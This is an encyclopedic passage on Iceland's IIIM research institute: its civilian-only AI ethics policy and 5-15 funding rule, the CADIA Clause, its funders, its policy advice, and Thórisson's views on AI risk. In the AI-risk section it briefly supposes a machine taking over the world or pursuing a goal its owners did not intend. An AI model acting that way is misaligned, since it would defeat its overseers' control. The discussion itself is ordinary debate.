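The board was worried about rising military spending, including on automated weapons, and about governments using technology to spy on law-abiding citizens, as Edward Snowden had revealed about the US National Security Agency. It thought AI could make both problems much worse. The board also saw a large imbalance between AI research for hostile purposes and research for peaceful ones, and thought reducing it might lower the risk of an arms race. In the press release, Thórisson called the policy fitting for a country with no standing army and "virtually no history of war in its 1100 years".

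The policy has four main rules:

- IIIM will not take on work intended to injure people or cause them severe distress, invade their privacy, violate human rights, break the law, or prepare for violence or war.
- It will stay out of any project where there is reasonable evidence of such activities, whoever the partners are.
- It will not accept funds explicitly meant to further a military agenda.
- It will not collaborate with organizations that military funds sponsor, even in part, or that military authorities control.

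The last rule is looser for civilian institutions, such as universities, that have done some military work. Under the "5-15 rule", IIIM excludes such an institution if military funds sponsored 15% or more of its projects over the past five years. An institution with 40 projects in that time could have five with military sponsors (12.5%) and still work with IIIM, but not six (15%).

The press release describes a stricter policy, against working with any organization "even partially funded by military in the last five years", and Robohub repeated this version. The written rule is more practical. The military paid for a large part of American AI research, so a total ban would probably have ruled out many possible university partners. But the rule counts projects regardless of their size. An institution could get half its budget from five military-funded projects out of 40 without breaking the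 limit, while a small group with six projects would fail if one were military-funded.

Judging research by who pays for it has a more basic problem. *Defence Research in European Universities*, a position paper from the League of European Research Universities, questions whether it is principled to refuse a defence ministry's money but accept a civilian agency's money for identical work. The paper also points out that research on autonomous systems can serve transport, healthcare robots and weapons guidance alike. IIIM's work for Rögg is an example. The NORRIS system finds lost hikers by locating their phones from a helicopter, but the same calculation would locate the phone of someone who was hiding.

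IIIM's rules partly avoid this objection because they also cover the purpose of a project. A civilian project with an unplanned military use would still pass. Thórisson came closest to a recorded reply in 2015, when he told Allan that the rest of the world seemed content to fund AI mostly through the military, and "we feel there is a need to counterbalance that". If the aim is to shift some research towards civilian goals, the policy can succeed even if an army later uses some of the results. This is a reasonable defence of refusing military money, though it doesn't explain why the limit for partners should be 15%.

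### The CADIA Clause

Thórisson also wrote the CADIA Clause with Brent Britton. Anyone can add this paragraph to a software licence to forbid users from using the software for military purposes or unethical activities. The clause relies on copyright law for its force.

Copyright protects the code but not the ideas behind it, so the clause cannot stop an army from reading a published method and writing its own program. The usual definition of open source rules out restrictions on how people use the software, so a program with the clause would not strictly count as open source.

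Civil Software Licenses, which have a similar aim, go further by forbidding sale to, or use by, any body with legal authority to use force against people, which would include the police. IIIM could not have used that wording for the patrol software it was developing for the Icelandic police in 2015. Its own policy allows police work if the project is lawful and respects privacy and human rights.

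### Was it the first such policy?

The press release called the policy the first research policy to reject technologies intended for military operations. Noel Sharkey (2015), in *Icelandic research institute shuns autonomous weapons*, applied the claim to AI research groups, and Robohub and Allan made similar claims. None of them seems to have checked it independently.

The broad version is wrong on IIIM's own evidence, since the institute praises Japan in the policy's preamble for keeping military research out of its universities for over half a century. According to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), many German universities and institutions have also adopted "civil clauses", voluntary commitments to work only for peaceful purposes. The narrower claim, that IIIM was the first AI laboratory with such a policy, may well be true, and the institute usually adds "as far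 as we know".

The policy attracted less attention than Thórisson had expected. He told Allan that people who had already thought about the subject were overwhelmingly positive, but few others had responded in the first weeks. At that year's AI Festival he gave a talk, *Why an AI Lab Needs an Ethics Policy*, urging other laboratories to adopt the policy or something like it.

Few seem to have done so. When IIIM updated *A Civilian A.I. Policy* on 6 April 2025, it wrote that the policy "may still hold a unique place in the world". The new version replaces Siri and Watson with ChatGPT and AlphaFold as examples of current AI, and acknowledges that civilian applied research has grown greatly. IIIM kept the same rules, including the 5-15 rule. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* describes how the European Commission and some national governments were questioning at the time whether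 civil clauses were still useful.

### Thórisson's view of AI risk

The policy came out while Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were publicly warning about AI. Thórisson did not share their fear that a machine might decide to take over the world. In the newsletter he argued that such scenarios rest on sweeping assumptions about the motives, limits and structure of future AGI systems, which nobody could know yet. He told Allan that current AI was "an advanced power tool", and that no mainstream laboratory had any idea how to make a machine that could decide one day that it liked playing with yo-yos. He already held this position in 2012, when IIIM publicised his answers to the interviewer Alexander Kruel as helping to dispel misconceptions about the risks of AI.

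He was much more worried about people. He wrote that governments hired hundreds of thousands of citizens to spy on their neighbours during the Cold War, and that a few PCs with AI software could soon do the same job. With a future AGI, he wrote, one person might do more than an army of spies and campaigners. In The Reykjavík Grapevine's *NOT SCARY* (2015), he said his biggest concern was a small elite controlling everyone else through privileged access to technology. He saw the loss of jobs to AI as a continuation of the industrial revolution, but thought it could happen faster because software spreads more easily than machinery.

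His argument that nobody can know the motives of future AGI systems does not rule out the takeover scenario, since those motives could be harmful. Thórisson also told Allan that a takeover would require truly self-programming systems, which his own group was trying to build. He said that work was at a very early stage, although he told the Grapevine the same autumn that it had just reached a major milestone.

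He gave a fuller answer a year later in The Reykjavík Grapevine's *The Rise Of The Machines* (2016). A self-driving car may have learned what a stop sign looks like, but nobody can predict what it will do when it encounters one full of bullet holes. Thórisson said his group's system could assess how reliable its own knowledge was, so it would recognise when it was unsure and choose the safest manoeuvre. It could therefore keep learning and become safer after it left the laboratory. This is a good answer to the problem of machines that make mistakes, but it does less to address a machine that understands its situation well and pursues a goal its owners did not intend.

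### Income after the founding grant

When the seven-year grant ended, IIIM had to rely on contracts and competitive funding. In the 2016 interview, Thórisson said the institute was working with companies including Össur, Rögg, Mint Solutions, Suitme, Svarmi and Costner. The institute has not published what they paid, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost state money their payments replaced.

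Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, is the best known of the institute's later funders. According to a post in *All posts by Kristinn Thorisson*, Cisco had partly funded the institute's research on new approaches to AI for three years. This research built on AERA, the learning system from the university's EU project. *Computer Weekly* covered it under the headline "Icelandic Research Could Revolutionise AI", which appears on Thórisson's page of posts as "IIIM Could Revolutionize AI".

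Cisco, IIIM and other partners also developed Ethosight, a system for analysing video. Ethosight adds a reasoning step to neural networks so that it can keep looking for clues and improve its interpretation of a scene, whereas conventional systems analyse each frame only once. It might detect, for example, that a child is playing near a hot stove. IIIM called it "possibly the first of its kind" to show cumulative learning, meaning that it improves its own knowledge of something over time.

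Ethosight fits IIIM's principles less well than the announcement suggests. Software that interprets people's behaviour on video in real time is useful for child safety, but also for the kind of surveillance the ethics policy warns about. Cisco planned to release Ethosight as open source, which would make it hard to control who used it. The announcements do not explain how IIIM applied the 5-15 rule to Cisco. The rule covers projects with military funding, but does not specify whether ordinary sales of equipment to armed forces count.

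The European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research, gave a proof-of-concept grant to IIIM and Inga Dóra Sigfúsdóttir, a professor at Reykjavík University and Columbia University, for a computer simulation of teenage substance use. The model was to combine biological, psychological and social factors so that towns and governments could evaluate prevention programmes and estimate the effects of changing them. Judging by the order of the institute's posts, the award came after the spring of 2021. The council gives these grants only to researchers it has already funded, so the award depended on Sigfúsdóttir's record.

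IIIM has a smaller part in EURIDICE, a European teaching project on digital technology and society. According to the project, the institute's tasks are lecturing, professional training, outreach, and helping to design and teach course modules.

This income has kept the institute going for more than a decade, but at roughly its original size. In 2011 it had more than half a dozen researchers and engineers, and it now lists eight staff, including Thórisson, and two affiliate researchers, Jacky Mallett and Pei Wang. Deon Garrett and Eric Nivel, who did much of the early research, are now alumni. The current staff include Jeff Thompson, who works on causal reasoning and self-programming systems, and Arash Sheikhlar, who has a doctorate from the university, builds prototypes and writes grant proposals.

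### Advice to government and the national AI centre

IIIM has also tried to influence Icelandic policy. When a committee under the prime minister was preparing a national AI policy, the institute sent it a 14-page report answering its questions. The committee had invited comments from the general public, so the submission alone does not show that IIIM had any special standing. IIIM says on its website that three government papers "benefited from our experience": a 2020 action plan on the fourth industrial revolution, the AI policy of April 2021 and an AI action plan of November 2024. It does not specify which of their recommendations it contributed.

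In October 2025 the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, an EU body that funds supercomputing, awarded an Icelandic group 700 million krónur for a national centre for AI and supercomputing. IIIM, which had received 400 million from Rannís by 2015, was not among the recipients. According to Reykjavik University's *ISK 1.4 Billion Allocated for Iceland to Establish National AI and Supercomputing* (2025), the Icelandic partners will contribute another 700 million krónur, mainly in staff time and facilities.

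Almannarómur, a language technology organization, leads the centre. The other five partners are the University of Iceland and its science park, Reykjavík University, the Icelandic Meteorological Office and the Árni Magnússon Institute for Icelandic Studies. The University of Iceland gives the same list. IIIM has no named role, though it may still contribute informally through Reykjavík University. IIIM's absence is notable because the centre is meant to help companies turn early innovation into finished products, which is very close to what the state funded IIIM to do in 2009.

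CADIA is also more prominent than IIIM in Nordic research. In February 2025 it joined the leading academic AI centres of Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway in a partnership called Nordic AIR. *National academic AI centers in the Nordics formalize collaboration*, an announcement from WASP, the Swedish member, names Thórisson as CADIA's director. IIIM's website lists Yngvi Björnsson as director, but other details on the page look old, so the Swedish announcement is probably right for 2025. In the announcement, Thórisson said that the Nordic countries should develop their own AI technology instead of letting other countries dictate what it is like.

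### The case against mainstream AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Thórisson responded with a post titled "Laughable Madness". He argued that the physicists who built the atomic bomb needed money to apply a theory of nuclear energy that other scientists had already verified, whereas AI has no comparable theory of intelligence to apply. The commission also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI projects top priority for supplies. Thórisson opposes military research, but his post opens with the scientific objection.

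The comparison with physics is fair, but the conclusion is too strong. Engineers ran steam engines for more than a century before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, and neural networks have kept improving since 2024 without an agreed theory of intelligence.

In May 2026 IIIM published a longer report, *Better Machine Intelligence*, which Thórisson (2026) summarised in *New IIIM Report* on the institute's website. It describes current AI as a threat to democracy, freedom and the national sovereignty of the Nordic countries. Neural networks are opaque, which makes them hard for societies to govern, and the main suppliers are American companies. The report recommends that "small-data nations" in the Nordic and Baltic region move away from this technology as far as possible and instead develop transparent systems that learn from little data. Thórisson says such systems already exist in research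 laboratories in Europe and elsewhere.

Harald Martens, a Norwegian professor emeritus who has worked for over 50 years on interpretable models that don't use neural networks, shares part of this view. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Can Europe create artificial intelligence that we actually understand* (2026), he argues that Europe should choose AI that is safer, cheaper and easier to understand.

But the region's political and business leaders have mostly wanted to use AI faster. More than 100 of them met in Copenhagen in August 2024. *AI Vision for the Nordic region* (Nordic-Baltic High-Level Forum on AI Readiness, 2025), which contains the organisers' recommendations, set the goal of leading the world in adopting AI at scale by 2030. It also described the Nordic and Baltic countries as rich in high-quality data that technical and legal barriers kept people from using. If that is right, better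 data sharing might solve much of the problem that IIIM proposes to solve with a new technology.

It is harder to tell whether the transparent systems work well enough. AERA's published interview experiment used a vocabulary of 100 words, and IIIM's summary does not name any transparent system that could replace current AI products. The recommendation would also direct money towards the kind of research Thórisson does. That is not a reason to dismiss it, but governments would want someone else to test the alternatives side by side.

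Thórisson also writes that current AI cannot yet take the jobs of a large part of the population, because "most tasks cannot be performed by statistical information alone". He cites no employment figures in the summary, and his reason is weaker than it looks because current products do not depend on statistics alone. They combine neural networks with ordinary software, as he acknowledges, and Ethosight, which IIIM helped to develop, also adds a reasoning step.

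His 2016 worry about the damaged stop sign is a stronger argument. A system that usually does a task well may still fail on an unfamiliar version of it, so an employer may need to keep someone to check its work. That could slow job losses, but the effect depends on how reliable the systems are, not on whether their methods are statistical.

### Three mission statements

IIIM's stated purpose has changed much less than its public role. The plan behind its 2009 founding was for an intermediary that would devote about 60% of its projects to outside questions. In its May 2015 newsletter, IIIM described itself as a nonprofit that "catalyzes innovation" by exchanging ideas, people, projects and intellectual property, with work "driven by the needs of industry". The 2026 mission statement still puts faster innovation first, but it no longer describes the work as driven by industry's needs.

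None of the three mentions peace, democracy or Nordic independence. The ethics policy has a broader aim, the "betterment of humankind", and IIIM now also describes itself on its website as "Iceland's first Think-&-Do Tank" in AI. In keeping with that label, its news page carries a two-part article by the researcher Marta Torrent on how states and other groups use misinformation to manipulate what people believe.

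The institute's involvement in basic research has also changed. In 2015 Thórisson told The Reykjavík Grapevine that IIIM did "very little basic research" and left it to the universities. Cisco later helped fund research at IIIM on new kinds of AI, and the institute's website now describes part of its work as "basic applied R&D", a phrase borrowed from DFKI.
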